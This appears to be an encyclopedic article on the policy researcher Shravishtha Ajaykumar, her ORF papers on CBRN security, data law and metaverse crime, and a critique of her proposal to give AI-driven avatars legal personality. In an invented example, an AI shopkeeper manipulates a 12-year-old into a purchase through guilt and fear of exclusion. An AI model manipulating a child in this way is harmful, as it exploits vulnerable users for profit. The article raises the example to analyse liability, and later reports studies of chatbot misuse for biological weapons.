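# Shravishtha Ajaykumar: career and published work on technology and security policy

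## Her career and her role at the Observer Research Foundation

Shravishtha Ajaykumar is an Indian policy researcher who writes about technology and security. She is an associate fellow at the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST) of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank headquartered in New Delhi. As of June 2026, ORF still listed her in this post. Her main subject is the security of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and materials. She has also written about Indian data protection law, the collection of biometric data, and crime in the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people act through avatars.

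### ORF and its technology centre

ORF began in 1990, when India was starting to open its economy. According to its own short history, *The Beginning*, its first job was to bring economists and policymakers together around an agenda for economic reform. It has since expanded into foreign policy, defence, energy, health and technology. ORF calls its research independent and non-partisan, though it works closely with both government and big business. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024), its honorary treasurer, Jagannatha Kumar, is chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, which also co-publishes with ORF, and its president, Samir Saran, edited a recent book with India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. These ties don't show that anyone steers the research, but they are relevant to readers of ORF's policy advice.

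The institute is also large. In the year that the annual report covers, it published more than 2,000 short articles and about 200 long papers, and its main conference, the Raisina Dialogue, drew over 3,600 people from 120 countries. A researcher who publishes through ORF therefore has a big platform but shares it with many colleagues.

CSST is the ORF centre that studies what governments call critical and emerging technologies. According to its mission statement, states now compete through these technologies while global rules for them lag behind, and the centre aims to offer an Indian view of both problems. It publishes papers and runs workshops. In August 2023, for example, it hosted a scenario-planning exercise on the future of cybersecurity with the University of California, Berkeley, and the World Economic Forum. It also takes part in technology discussions around the Quad, the grouping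 of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. For the following year, ORF planned to expand the centre's work into new fields, including genetic engineering, on which Ajaykumar has written a paper.

Ajaykumar's declared specialism combines two subjects the centre had already worked on, CBRN security and artificial intelligence. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, the centre's director in 2024, had written for ORF on chemical, biological and radiological security in India, and on nuclear security with Pulkit Mohan. The digital policy website dig.watch describes ORF's AI research as mainly about governance, norms and military uses, and cites a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons. By June 2026 the director was Sameer Patil, who had earlier written with Ajaykumar on data protection.

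Ajaykumar was listed as an associate fellow in ORF's 2024 staff list and still held that rank in 2026. Associate fellows are mid-level researchers. The institute's organisation chart places them below distinguished fellows, senior fellows and fellows, and above junior fellows and research assistants.

### Earlier work and other roles

Most public information about her career comes from her ORF staff profile, *Shravishtha Ajaykumar*. The profile lists her research areas as CBRN strategy and security, and their overlap with geospatial technology (mapping, satellite imagery and other data tied to location), AI, data and cybersecurity.

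Before joining ORF, Ajaykumar was joint head of the Centre for Knowledge Sovereignty, where she led what her ORF profile calls research-based policy advocacy for public- and private-sector "stakeholders". The profile doesn't specify whether these were clients or partners. She also led the organisation in a number of events intended to start a discussion of cybersecurity in India.

The profile lists three further roles:

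- director of Isenex Consulting;
- project officer for the *Youth Solutions Report* of the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network (UN SDSN), which links universities and research institutes working on the UN's development goals;
- member of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, both in a local chapter and in a special interest group.

ORF describes the Isenex post as current, so she seems to combine consulting with her fellowship. The profile does not identify Isenex's clients or show whether its business relates to the subjects she writes about. It also omits her education, the dates of her posts, how she came to technology policy and the names of the cybersecurity events.

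Ajaykumar has also written a book on a different subject, clothing. ORF summarises the topic of *Seamingly Cultural*, a paperback from Notion Press, as the sociological implications of what people wear. According to the bookseller's description, she argues that even people with no interest in fashion take part in it unintentionally, and that clothes carry the politics and personality of the wearer and the period. She also discusses India's place in the history of the clothing trade, which she thinks has gone largely unrecognised. Later topics include fashion's drawbacks, digital fashion, and clothing as soft power, meaning a country's ability to influence others by attraction. The bookseller lists the book under design and gives no publication date, so it is hard to say whether it came out before or after she moved into security.

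ORF's profile of her is largely reliable on her present job, since ORF knows whom it employs and at what rank, and its staff lists from two different years agree. It is also a fair guide to her declared interests, because institutes write these texts to tell journalists and officials whom to call about what. For posts elsewhere, ORF is presumably repeating what she supplied, and because the text is undated, a post described with a word like "currently" may have ended. Words such as "led" and "jump-start" are common in professional biographies, and the profile gives no figures or outcomes to support them. It is not evidence of whether officials have acted on her advice or whether her arguments are any good, and readers can judge the arguments only from the papers.

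### Publications since 2022

ORF classes its Expert Speak series as essays, and its issue briefs, special reports and occasional papers as long-form work. An Expert Speak commentary is a short opinion article, often tied to something in the news. An issue brief is a footnoted policy paper that reviews a problem and makes recommendations. *Emerging Technologies in the Development and Delivery of CBRN Threats* (Ajaykumar, December 2024), ORF's issue brief number 768, is typical. It describes how large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), 3D printing and drones could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to build and use, and proposes domestic regulation and international cooperation. Readers can check a brief's claims against the sources in its footnotes, whereas with a commentary they have to rely more on the author's judgement.

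Occasional papers are research papers in a separate numbered series. Ajaykumar's include *Navigating considerations of global governance, national strategies, and ethics in biowarfare* (2023) and *Strengthening CBRN Security in India*, which argues for an overarching national strategy and more cooperation with the Quad and regional partners. Special reports are a looser category. Three of her four are sets of recommendations to India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

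The table lists twelve long-form works. Their titles and co-authors come mostly from the centre's publication list, ORF's *Issue Briefs*, which has no dates. Approximate dates are based on the order of that list, which runs from newest to oldest, or on the law that the paper discusses.

| Date | Title | Format | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2023 | *National Data Governance Framework Policy* | Special report | Anirban Sarma, Basu Chandola, Trisha Ray |
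| 2022 to early 2023 | *Draft Amendments to the IT (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* | Special report | Basu Chandola, Anirban Sarma |
| 2022 to early 2023 | *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022* | Special report | Trisha Ray, Sameer Patil |
| August 2023 | *Navigating Considerations of Global Governance, National Strategies, and Ethics in Biowarfare* | Occasional paper | None |
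| Second half of 2023 | *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* | Issue brief | Amoha Basrur, Vaishnavi Sharma |
| October 2023 | *Ethical and Regulatory Considerations in the Collection and Use of Biometric Data* | Occasional paper | None |
| December 2023 | *Crime and Punishment in the Metaverse* | Issue brief | None |
| December 2023 | *The Quad's contribution to revolutionising biotechnology strategies* | Special report | None |
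| 2024 | *Laboratory Biosafety in India* | Issue brief | None |
| 2024 | *The Ethical and Security Implications of Genetic Engineering* | Issue brief | None |
| Probably November 2024 | *Strengthening CBRN Security in India* | Occasional paper | None |
| December 2024 | *Emerging Technologies in the Development and Delivery of CBRN Threats* | Issue brief | None |

The exact dates for 2023 come from the annual report, which lists several papers under July 2023 that look much older, including one on China's trade status "beyond 2016". Some of its dates therefore probably mark when a paper was re-posted on the website. The ZBW, a German economics library, also catalogues the biowarfare paper under 2023.

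The table shows a fairly clear change of subject. All four of her co-authored works are about Indian rules for data and the internet, and three of these are the recommendations to the ministry. Through those recommendations she took part in the public debate over India's data law while it was still in draft, but they don't show whether the ministry adopted any of the proposals. She was the sole author of all the works on biology or weapons. In 2023 she wrote on both subjects, and in 2024 all four of her long papers were on biological or wider CBRN risks. Her profile lists CBRN first and data later, which fits her later work better than her earlier work.

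Her commentaries lean the same way. The centre's list has twelve by her in the Expert Speak series, all without co-authors, and eleven deal with some part of the CBRN field. They cover a lot of ground:

- the access of non-state groups to dangerous pathogens;
- a proposal to bring narcotics under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical arms;
- the nuclear side of the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan;
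- the cybersecurity of chemical plants;
- the use of AI in nuclear security;
- the representation of women in biosecurity leadership.

The twelfth is about China's ambitions in geospatial technology. ORF lists these pieces among articles on the CrowdStrike software failure of July 2024 and the exploding Hezbollah pagers of that September, so they date from 2024 or close to it. She published a dozen commentaries and four long papers in about a year, which helps explain why the commentaries move so quickly from one weapon or treaty to the next.

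None of these titles is devoted to children's online safety. Her closest work is on users' safety in virtual worlds, in the metaverse brief and in commentaries from 2022 that are too old for the centre's list. In its 2024 report, ORF chose that brief as one of four "prominent publications" from CSST. ORF is her employer and made the selection itself, so the choice is better evidence of what ORF wanted to show its readers than of how outsiders received the paper.

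ORF also publishes in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, and her profile has a heading for each language, but no translated titles appear under them. The December 2024 brief is her latest work with a firm date. The centre's list ends in the autumn of 2024, so it does not show whether she published anything in 2025 or 2026, when she was still on the staff.

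## Online safety, minors and responsibility for AI-driven avatars

In *Crime and Punishment in the Metaverse*, Ajaykumar (2023) reviews the risks to people in immersive virtual worlds and the rules that might protect them. The brief draws on laws, academic papers, consultancy reports and news stories, and presents no original data. It mentions children several times but also covers defamation, censorship, cryptocurrency and attacks on power grids. Her most unusual proposal is for the law to treat an avatar, the figure that represents a user or a program, as a legal person separate from whoever made it.

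### Two commentaries from 2022

In *Gender based violence in private online spaces*, an ORF commentary of 23 June 2022, she had already argued that anonymity does more damage in private channels than in public ones. A woman who is abused on a public forum can call on her community to push back, but in direct messages she faces the sender alone. Reporting is also harder in private channels, because some people feel guilty about reporting a "connection" or don't see a familiar contact's behaviour as harassment. On a professional network like LinkedIn, the harasser may also be outside any employer's control.

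According to the commentary, reports of online harassment rose by 110 per cent between 2018 and 2020, and sexual exploitation made up 6.6 per cent of cybercrime in 2020. Neither figure separates private channels from public ones, so they can't be used to test her main claim. Her discussion of platforms' own safeguards is more useful. She writes that dating apps introduced photo verification to keep out fake profiles but that, combined with user complaints, it led automated systems to ban transgender people's accounts.

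She argues that governments, platforms and whole industries should regulate together, because regulation at only one level leaves loopholes. Her account of existing law contains errors. She places section 66A, on offensive messages, in the Indian Penal Code, but it belonged to the Information Technology Act, and India's Supreme Court struck it down in 2015. She also writes that section 67A can make the viewer of a lewd image liable, but that section punishes people who publish or transmit sexually explicit material.

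The second commentary, *Democratising the Internet: Landscape of digital markets and its impact*, is about competition between platforms. ORF published it on 28 September 2022 and a Hindi version that October. Ajaykumar cites it in the metaverse brief to support a point about two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. She expects their limits on targeted and push advertising to protect privacy and reduce the dominance of a few large companies.

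### Avatars, censorship and virtual money

Ajaykumar describes a metaverse that develops in four stages. At first, users only see and hear the virtual world. Suits that simulate touch come next, then devices that pass signals directly to the brain, and finally a world that users can't distinguish from the physical one. She places the technology of 2023 in the first stage, with some companies moving into the second. Much of this scheme comes from a post on the blogging site Medium, so her warnings about existing games have a firmer basis than her warnings about brain links.

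Her first concern is avatars, which let people act anonymously. No single country has jurisdiction over a decentralised world. Someone can copy another person's likeness to defame them or steal their identity. Rules on assault also have to distinguish an attack from ordinary play, since many games are based on shooting people. Avatars that run on AI learn from each interaction, so over time it becomes harder to trace their actions to one user or programmer.

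Ajaykumar discusses censorship by both governments and other users. She accepts that authorities may need to restrict harmful material such as medical misinformation, but does not think this entitles them to suppress speech that merely offends them. Users silence one another through "griefing", a gaming term for harassment that includes insults, publishing private details and virtual assault. She thinks immersion makes this worse because people identify with their avatars. *Contextualising Online Harms in the Metaverse*, a later academic study, supports the general worry that immersion can magnify a harmful encounter, but describes the wider effects as largely unexplored.

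The third area is decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run on blockchains without a bank. Ajaykumar points to "rug-pulling", in which a seller promotes a digital asset and disappears with the buyers' money, and to unclear ownership, since a buyer may own a digital token of a picture without owning the copyright. She puts the market for "skins", the outfits that avatars wear, at US$40 billion in 2022, and mentions a buyer who paid US$450,000 for virtual land beside a celebrity's plot. She writes that the game *Axie Infinity* grew from 30,000 players to a million between April and August 2022, but the year is wrong, because the newspaper story she cites appeared in August 2021.

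### What she writes about minors

Ajaykumar writes that most of the metaverse in 2023 consisted of gaming platforms such as Roblox and Sandbox, which appeal to young people. She considers minors more vulnerable than adults to predatory behaviour by companies and other users.

The risk from companies comes from machine learning, software that finds patterns in data. A game can use it to adjust the difficulty to the player, but Ajaykumar argues that the same technique can push players into giving up personal data or making purchases they didn't intend. She makes this point about players in general and offers no measurements for children. As for the risk from other users, she reports that sex offenders have used virtual reality to find vulnerable players, and that investigators have used it to find offenders. Her source for the first claim is a British tabloid's story about a chatroom, which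 shows that the danger exists but not how common it is.

Ajaykumar suggests that metaverse rules could copy protections from the Digital Services Act, and she wants guidelines for each platform to protect minors from abuse. None of the six headings in her closing recommendations is about children, and her remarks on child safety are spread through the rest of the paper.

She went further into how games make money in *Regulating online gaming*, a commentary published in May 2023. India's ministry for information technology had just amended its rules to require age checks, parental consent and a complaints process for online games, but the amendments covered only games that involve wagering. Ajaykumar objected that they missed addiction, "pay-to-win" purchases that give players an advantage, and loot boxes (paid bundles with unknown contents). The ministry had also left the definition of "user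 harm" to the industry's self-regulatory bodies.

### Registration and legal personality

Ajaykumar's remedy has five main parts, which work roughly in this order:

1. Each person registers one avatar, and the registration creates a permanent contractual obligation.
2. The law gives avatars a legal personality separate from their users. It treats AI-driven avatars like companies, which can owe money and face penalties in their own name.
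3. A layered system governs the AI. The first layer deals with data and the accountability of algorithms, the second applies ethical norms, and the third assigns legal responsibility.
4. Data protection law extends to movements and involuntary reactions, such as eye movements, as well as fixed features like fingerprints.
5. An international body monitors the metaverse. It could belong to the United Nations or be independent, with a policing wing under Interpol that answers to no single government.

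The fourth part addresses a real problem, since a headset can record what holds a child's attention. But she overstates the gap in the law. India's data protection act covers any digital data about an identifiable person, including eye movements that a company links to an account, though it has no stricter category for biometric data of any kind.

In an invented example, 12-year-old Meera plays in a virtual world where a games studio runs an AI-driven shopkeeper called Tara. Tara's software has learned from thousands of earlier conversations that young players spend more after hearing that their friends will leave them behind. It tells Meera this, and she buys a costume for 4,000 rupees with her father's saved card. Nobody at the studio wrote the line or told the software to use it.

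Under the proposal, Meera's father would look Tara up in the register and bring his complaint against the avatar. Tara itself could be liable to a penalty. The programmers would escape liability if they were not directly responsible, because Ajaykumar thinks it unfair to blame them for behaviour that software learned on its own. They would bear more responsibility if the studio's records showed that they had trained Tara to target children. If Tara had also tracked Meera's eyes to time its pitch, the wider biometric rules would apply. The international body could help if the studio was abroad.

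Unlike a company, Tara has no assets to pay a fine with unless the law makes the studio provide them. Ajaykumar doesn't propose any minimum capital or compulsory insurance, so Meera's father could win his case and recover nothing.

Ordinary Indian law gives him two routes against the studio, which took the money and is better able to pay. Under the Indian Contract Act of 1872, a minor can't make a binding contract, so he could argue that the sale was void and ask for a refund, though the use of his card might complicate the claim. India's consumer regulator also issued guidelines against manipulative design in November 2023, a month before the brief came out. They prohibit "confirm shaming", the use of fear, shame or guilt to push someone into a purchase.

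### Would personality protect the people behind the avatar?

The example points to the main weakness of avatar personality. An avatar that has its own liability but no money could easily take the blame and shield the people who profit from it. Ajaykumar wants avatar personality to do the opposite and stop users from hiding behind their avatars or making scapegoats of them.

Some of Ajaykumar's own sources make this case against her. She cites *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, for the claim that arguments for robot personality also extend to avatars. The paper accepts that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, but concludes that it shouldn't, because doing so is morally unnecessary and would make it harder to hold anyone to account when the system violates someone's rights. One of the paper's precedents is the International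 Tin Council, an intergovernmental body with its own legal personality that ran out of money in 1985. The British courts refused to make its member states pay its debts.

She also cites S. M. Solaiman's *Legal Personality of Robots, Corporations, Idols and Chimpanzees* (2017) in support of separate identities for avatars, but Solaiman concludes that robots don't qualify as legal persons. Both works set out the arguments in favour, so it is legitimate to cite them as guides to the debate. However, Ajaykumar doesn't tell her readers that the authors reject the idea, which makes the proposal look better supported than it is.

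The best reply on her behalf comes from company law. Courts can sometimes hold owners liable when they use a company for fraud, and directors remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. A law on avatars could keep both rules and add compulsory insurance. Ajaykumar's wording allows this, since she would spare users and programmers only when they are not directly responsible. Legal personality might then help a victim who can't prove that any particular human was at fault, because the victim could still sue the insured avatar.

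This reply works, but it makes the avatar's legal personality almost redundant. A law could get the same result, with one fewer party to sue, by making the operator liable for whatever its avatar does and requiring the operator to carry insurance. One of her own examples also suggests that courts can manage without it. She mentions the sale of digital tokens with images of Hermès's Birkin handbags as a wrong that avatars might commit. In February 2023, a New York jury found the human artist who sold them liable under ordinary trademark law.

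### Registration and privacy

Enforcing a limit of one avatar per person requires checking each person's identity. Ajaykumar writes that there is no way to confirm a virtual identity "without crossing lines of data privacy", but then recommends registration to limit both identity theft and the loss of privacy. A central register would be a valuable target for thieves and for governments that want to identify critics, which is the kind of official power she worries about when discussing censorship. Her 2022 commentary also includes evidence that identity checks on dating apps shut out transgender users.

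A better design could address much of this. A trusted body could check each person once and issue a digital token. Platforms would see only the token, and the person's name would stay sealed unless a court ordered its release. That would preserve everyday anonymity and still let the police trace an offender. It wouldn't justify limiting each person to one avatar, because people have good reasons to keep their work and private identities apart, and a studio may need hundreds of characters. Registering only the avatars that sell things or run on AI would be less intrusive and would still cover Tara.

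### Indian law and the metaverse market since 2023

India has since put more of the responsibility on companies. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in August 2023, treats everyone under 18 as a child. It requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before processing a child's data, and it bans behavioural monitoring of children and advertising targeted at them, with some exemptions. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to 2 billion rupees.

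The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025. A company must check that the person giving consent is an identifiable adult. It can use reliable identity and age details that it already holds or that the parent supplies, or a virtual token from an authorised body. As issued, the rules bring these duties into force after 18 months, in May 2027. In the invented example, the studio would then need the father's consent to process Meera's data, and could face a penalty for monitoring her behaviour to sell her things. A child who lies about her age could still avoid the consent check.

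India also replaced its Penal Code with a new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, in July 2024. Ajaykumar had called India's cyber laws more comprehensive than those of many comparable countries, relying on a source from 2011. Pandey, a law student, however, finds gaps in how both codes deal with sexual harassment in virtual reality in the article *Behind the Avatars, Real Voices Cry*, and calls for reforms, particularly to protect children. Equality Now's *Experiencing technology-facilitated gender-based violence in India* (2025) also discusses the limitations of the legal framework.

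Parliament went further on gaming than the 2023 amendments. The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act of 2025 bans online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance, as the University of Exeter's *“Exploitative” online money gaming in India causing financial, health and social harm* explains. In her 2023 commentary, Ajaykumar wrote that blanket bans on gambling had proved ineffective in many countries, and she preferred taxation. The ban also does not address much of her complaint about in-app purchases. Meera's costume, for example, offers no prospect of winnings, so it would fall outside the Act.

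*Building a Regulatory Framework for Online Gaming in India* (Awasthi and Ajaykumar, 2026), a special report published in March 2026, collects five authors' responses to the Act. Ajaykumar's chapter discusses fears that state agencies could misuse the regulations. In their introduction, the editors call the Act timely but see gaps in its enforcement. They also repeat a government estimate that 450 million Indians lose nearly 200 billion rupees a year on real-money games. That averages about 440 rupees (around US$5) each, so the serious harm must fall on a much smaller group who lose far more.

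The market forecast in the metaverse brief now looks implausible. Ajaykumar, citing the consultancy McKinsey, writes that the metaverse was worth US$120 billion in mid-2022 and would reach about US$5 trillion by 2030. In McKinsey's report, *Value Creation in the Metaverse* (2022), the first figure is the amount that companies and investors had put into the field in five months, including Microsoft's planned purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard. The second is an upper estimate, and about half of it is online shopping.

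The forecast period has four years left, but the industry is far behind the predicted growth. Reality Labs, Meta's headset and virtual-world division, lost US$17.7 billion in 2024 on revenue of about US$2.1 billion. In January 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's staff as it moved money from the metaverse to wearable devices. This weakens the case for a new global regulator more than the case for protecting children in games, which already have an estimated 568 million players in India.

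## Artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear security

In December 2023, ORF published Ajaykumar's commentary *Global collaboration in integrated AI and biotech*. She argues that the two fields are merging faster than governments are writing rules for them, and that countries should work together to regulate the combination. Her opening example is the xenobot, a tiny living machine that scientists built from frog cells in 2020 and that can assemble copies of itself.

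Most of the benefits she describes are medical. In drug discovery, AI can help researchers choose a target in the body, screen compounds, design new ones and plan clinical trials. In personalised medicine, it can use a patient's genes to predict which diseases they are likely to develop and which treatments will suit them. She gives no results from these uses, so the list reflects what people hoped for in 2023.

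Ajaykumar thinks predictions about who will fall ill could reinforce racial and caste bias. Citing a report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she warns that chatbots could help people with no scientific training develop biological weapons. She also worries that self-replicating organisms could escape human control. Xenobots are weak evidence for that, because they copied themselves only in dishes that researchers had stocked with loose frog cells.

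Ajaykumar concludes that governments should "create compliance measures with innovation, not after the impact of innovation". She wants every country to have a biotechnology policy that does more than fund research. It would set ethical rules for the use of public data, stop unauthorised people from developing biological agents, and prevent disease prediction that deepens social divisions. She doesn't specify who would check a new tool, or whether they would check it before development or before release. The commentary also has no equivalent of her layered model for AI-driven avatars, which at least put data, ethics and legal responsibility in order.

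Her survey of existing policy was already out of date. She writes that no leading economy explicitly discussed the overlap of AI and biotechnology, but a US executive order issued six weeks earlier had told agencies to study how AI could increase biological threats. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at the UK's AI summit that November, also names biotechnology as an area of particular concern. Her broader criticism that there is too little regulation holds up better, since President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. In India, speakers at the 2026 AI summit presented "BioAI" as a strategic priority under the government's biotechnology policy, according to Voice&Data's *AI biology convergence gains momentum at India AI summit*. This official attention doesn't in itself supply the ethical rules she asked for.

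### Genetic engineering and unequal data

Ajaykumar returned to bias and weapons in *The Ethical and Security Implications of Genetic Engineering*, published in August 2024 as ORF issue brief 723. She starts with CRISPR, a tool that lets scientists change DNA at a chosen point, and its most notorious use. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui confirmed the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The next year a court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence.

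She worries that parents who can afford it might choose their children's looks or intelligence, which would widen inequality and give the children no say. She also worries that genetic changes passed to later generations could revive eugenics, the project of "improving" humanity by controlling which traits people inherit, and add to the stigma against disabled people and oppressed communities. On security, she fears that attackers could build a weapon to target communities whose members marry within the group and therefore share genetic traits. She offers no evidence that this is possible, and calls the prospect only "not unimaginable".

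The brief also explains how the caste bias she discussed in her earlier commentary might arise. People's genes affect how they respond to medicines, and much of the research on this was done on people of European descent. Southern Indians, tribal groups and some disadvantaged castes have less in common genetically with Europeans than northern Indians do. An AI tool that recommends doses might therefore work well for a patient in Delhi and badly for one from a tribal community, even if its data didn't include caste. Ajaykumar gives no figures for the size of this difference, but the danger is more specific and plausible than the ethnic weapon.

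### What the existing rules leave out

In February 1975, more than 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for moving DNA between organisms. They matched types of containment to four levels of risk. Ajaykumar objects that the meeting left out ordinary citizens and focused on laboratory safety, with too little attention to social and environmental effects. She also lists Asilomar among "global treaties", but it produced guidelines with no legal force of their own.

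The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, requires informed consent to medical treatment and prohibits genetic changes that descendants would inherit. Ajaykumar thinks it ties human dignity too closely to biology and relies too much on each member state to write and enforce its own laws. She also objects that such definitions ignore diseases that harm people indirectly by attacking crops or livestock, which seems a misplaced criticism of a treaty about medicine. She describes the 29 countries that ratified it as members of the European Union, which has 27 members.

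Her most important claim is that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) must expand to cover gene modification. Yet she writes in the same brief that engineering a more virulent agent would already violate it. The treaty applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers edited organisms as well as natural ones.

Enforcement is the bigger problem, as Ajaykumar explained in her 2023 paper on biowarfare. The BWC has no verification system, states report on themselves, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto an investigation. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes the same mismatch between what the treaties prohibit and what anyone can monitor. But her wish to expand the BWC has some support. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit,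 proposes rethinking the definition, partly because new biological tools could damage infrastructure.

Ajaykumar seems to have changed her mind between August and December 2024. In her December brief on emerging technologies, she writes that the norms of the biological and chemical conventions "do not need to be adjusted", and asks for regular meetings on new technologies instead. She interviewed several specialists for the brief and reports that most doubted the value of adding wording about particular technologies. She doesn't mention that her August brief had asked for something different. The later position is stronger, because a treaty that lists technologies soon goes out of date.

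The August brief ends with nine principles for regulation. They include informed consent, public involvement, fair access to treatment, long-term monitoring, and similar rules across countries so that researchers can't move to the most lenient one. An ethics committee would regularly discuss which genes society regards as "good" or "bad". Ajaykumar also recommends that other countries copy the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, though it is only an advisory body.

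### Bans, moratoriums, products and processes

Two of the nine principles are hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief. Ajaykumar argues that bans on technology are often ineffective because they discourage innovation and bind only people who already follow rules, while hostile states and terrorists ignore them. About a page later, she proposes temporary moratoriums on some uses of genetic engineering until scientists understand them better.

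The two positions are compatible for medicine and ordinary research. Her objection to bans is mainly about warfare, while a moratorium on editing embryos, for example, would apply to clinics and universities, which have to follow rules because they need licences and funding. A temporary pause also hinders innovation less than a permanent ban. The He case shows that a determined scientist can still break the rules, but also that a court can punish him.

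For weapons, her argument against bans counts equally against the moratorium, since a terrorist who ignores a ban will ignore a moratorium. It also conflicts with her reliance on the BWC, which is itself a ban. She would need to say that bans are useful even when some people break them, because they let other states identify and punish a violation. Elsewhere in the brief, she blames a voluntary moratorium for slowing governance, but she doesn't say whether hers would be compulsory, who would impose it or what evidence would end it.

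Ajaykumar supports regulating both products and processes, with priority for products. Regulating a product means judging the finished organism or treatment, whereas regulating a process means controlling the technique that made it. She heads one principle "Product-driven over process-driven governance", then concludes that governance should cover both processes and applications. The conflict is mostly one of wording, because under that heading she already calls for oversight of products "alongside" the ethics of the process, with more attention to products.

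That priority makes sense for a crop or a gene therapy, where the same technique can produce something harmless or harmful. It is less suitable for research on dangerous pathogens, because an accident can happen before there is a finished product to inspect. She also demands safeguards during innovation, which suggests controlling the process. The brief would be more consistent if she let the balance between product and process vary with the danger of the work, as her separate principle on grading risks would allow.

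### Nuclear security and a national strategy

Ajaykumar's main work on nuclear security is *In Pursuit of Nuclear Security*, an August 2024 ORF monograph she wrote with Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, Sameer Patil and Prateek Tripathi. Three days later, the four published a shorter article, *Nuclear Security Takes Priority Amid India's Renewed Push for Nuclear Power*, in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. The article doesn't list individual contributions, so its argument should be attributed to all four.

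They note that India plans to increase its nuclear generating capacity by about 70 per cent by 2029 and to reach 100 gigawatts by 2047, and argue that security has to keep up. They consider India's laws and institutions robust but want cybersecurity to become a core part of the system, with better training, more information sharing and simulated attacks. In the monograph, they consider domestic armed groups unlikely to acquire a nuclear weapon and are more worried about cyberattacks and "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

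Their main example is the 2019 cyberattack on the Kudankulam nuclear plant. The plant's operator said the malware had reached an administrative computer separate from the control systems. The incident supports their call for better defences, but it does not show that the attackers could have caused an accident.

The four authors are less convincing on India's reputation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's security index ranks India below Pakistan, which they attribute partly to India's lack of openness and partly to the compilers' "tick-mark approach". Secrecy may well lower the score, but it also stops outsiders from checking their favourable view. Their companion article in ThePrint, *Three sides of India's nuclear security regime*, credits "independent institutions" with keeping nuclear sites secure. But Ajaykumar's own paper on CBRN strategy, published that November, mentions a 2011 bill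 that would have replaced the nuclear regulator with an independent authority. An act of December 2025 has since replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, on which they base their account, and given the regulator a statutory footing.

In that November paper, *Strengthening CBRN Security in India*, Ajaykumar proposes a national strategy that would put one authority in charge. Responsibility is currently spread across several ministries with other priorities, which could follow different protocols in a crisis. She reviews the existing laws and systems one by one and lists what each leaves out. Many chemical detectors are outdated, for instance, and India has no single law on biosecurity. This review makes the strategy the best supported of her proposals for new institutions.

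The paper is less reliable on foreign policy. One row of a table lists India as both having signed and not having signed the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism. The article in The Diplomat correctly lists India as a party. Ajaykumar also suggests that India could lead an "Indo-Pacific NATO", an idea associated with the Japanese politician Shigeru Ishiba, and writes as if India were already pursuing one. India's foreign minister, Jaishankar, had publicly distanced the country from Ishiba's idea the month before. Her other suggestion, to share intelligence and hold joint exercises through the Quad, is more realistic because India already belongs to it.

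Her papers also propose a lot of new bodies:

- a coordinating agency for biotechnology, modelled on India's space agency (August 2023);
- a national security commission on biotechnology (August 2024);
- a lead authority for all CBRN threats (November 2024);
- an ethics committee on CBRN technologies, and a separate committee under the border forces to assess threats (December 2024).

She doesn't explain how these would divide the work. If India created all of them, it could reproduce the fragmentation that she wants a national strategy to fix.

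### The chatbot warning in 2026

When Ajaykumar warned about chatbots in 2023, she had little evidence. The MIT report she mentions is probably *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice and colleagues, which she cites in her December 2024 brief. It describes a class exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers were worrying, but no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots had added. The research institute RAND made that comparison in a study published in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams that used a chatbot and those of teams that didn't.

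AI models have improved greatly since then. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. Answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, but the result makes it hard to dismiss her warning by arguing that chatbots know too little.

Experts still disagree about the size of the danger, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US response to Covid-19 under President Biden, told Axios that only "a very small tweak" separates some medical research from making a virus more harmful. Jha has a commercial interest in the subject, having since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. Another ORF brief, *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, calls for a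 nuanced assessment of the risks. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned in late 2025 that bioterrorism by non-state groups was no longer a distant prospect, according to India TV's *The bioweapon time bomb* (2025).

Experts are concerned about recent evidence of actual misuse. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described five cases in which scientists had used it for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. According to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, some of the users belonged to state-backed research groups. Leong's headline makes a stronger claim than Gounder's description, since research that could support a weapon isn't necessarily an attempt to build one.

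These cases support Ajaykumar's general concern about AI and biological weapons, but not her prediction about non-specialists. They don't refute that prediction either, because they come from one company's monitoring, which excludes anything the company failed to detect and anything people did with other chatbots.

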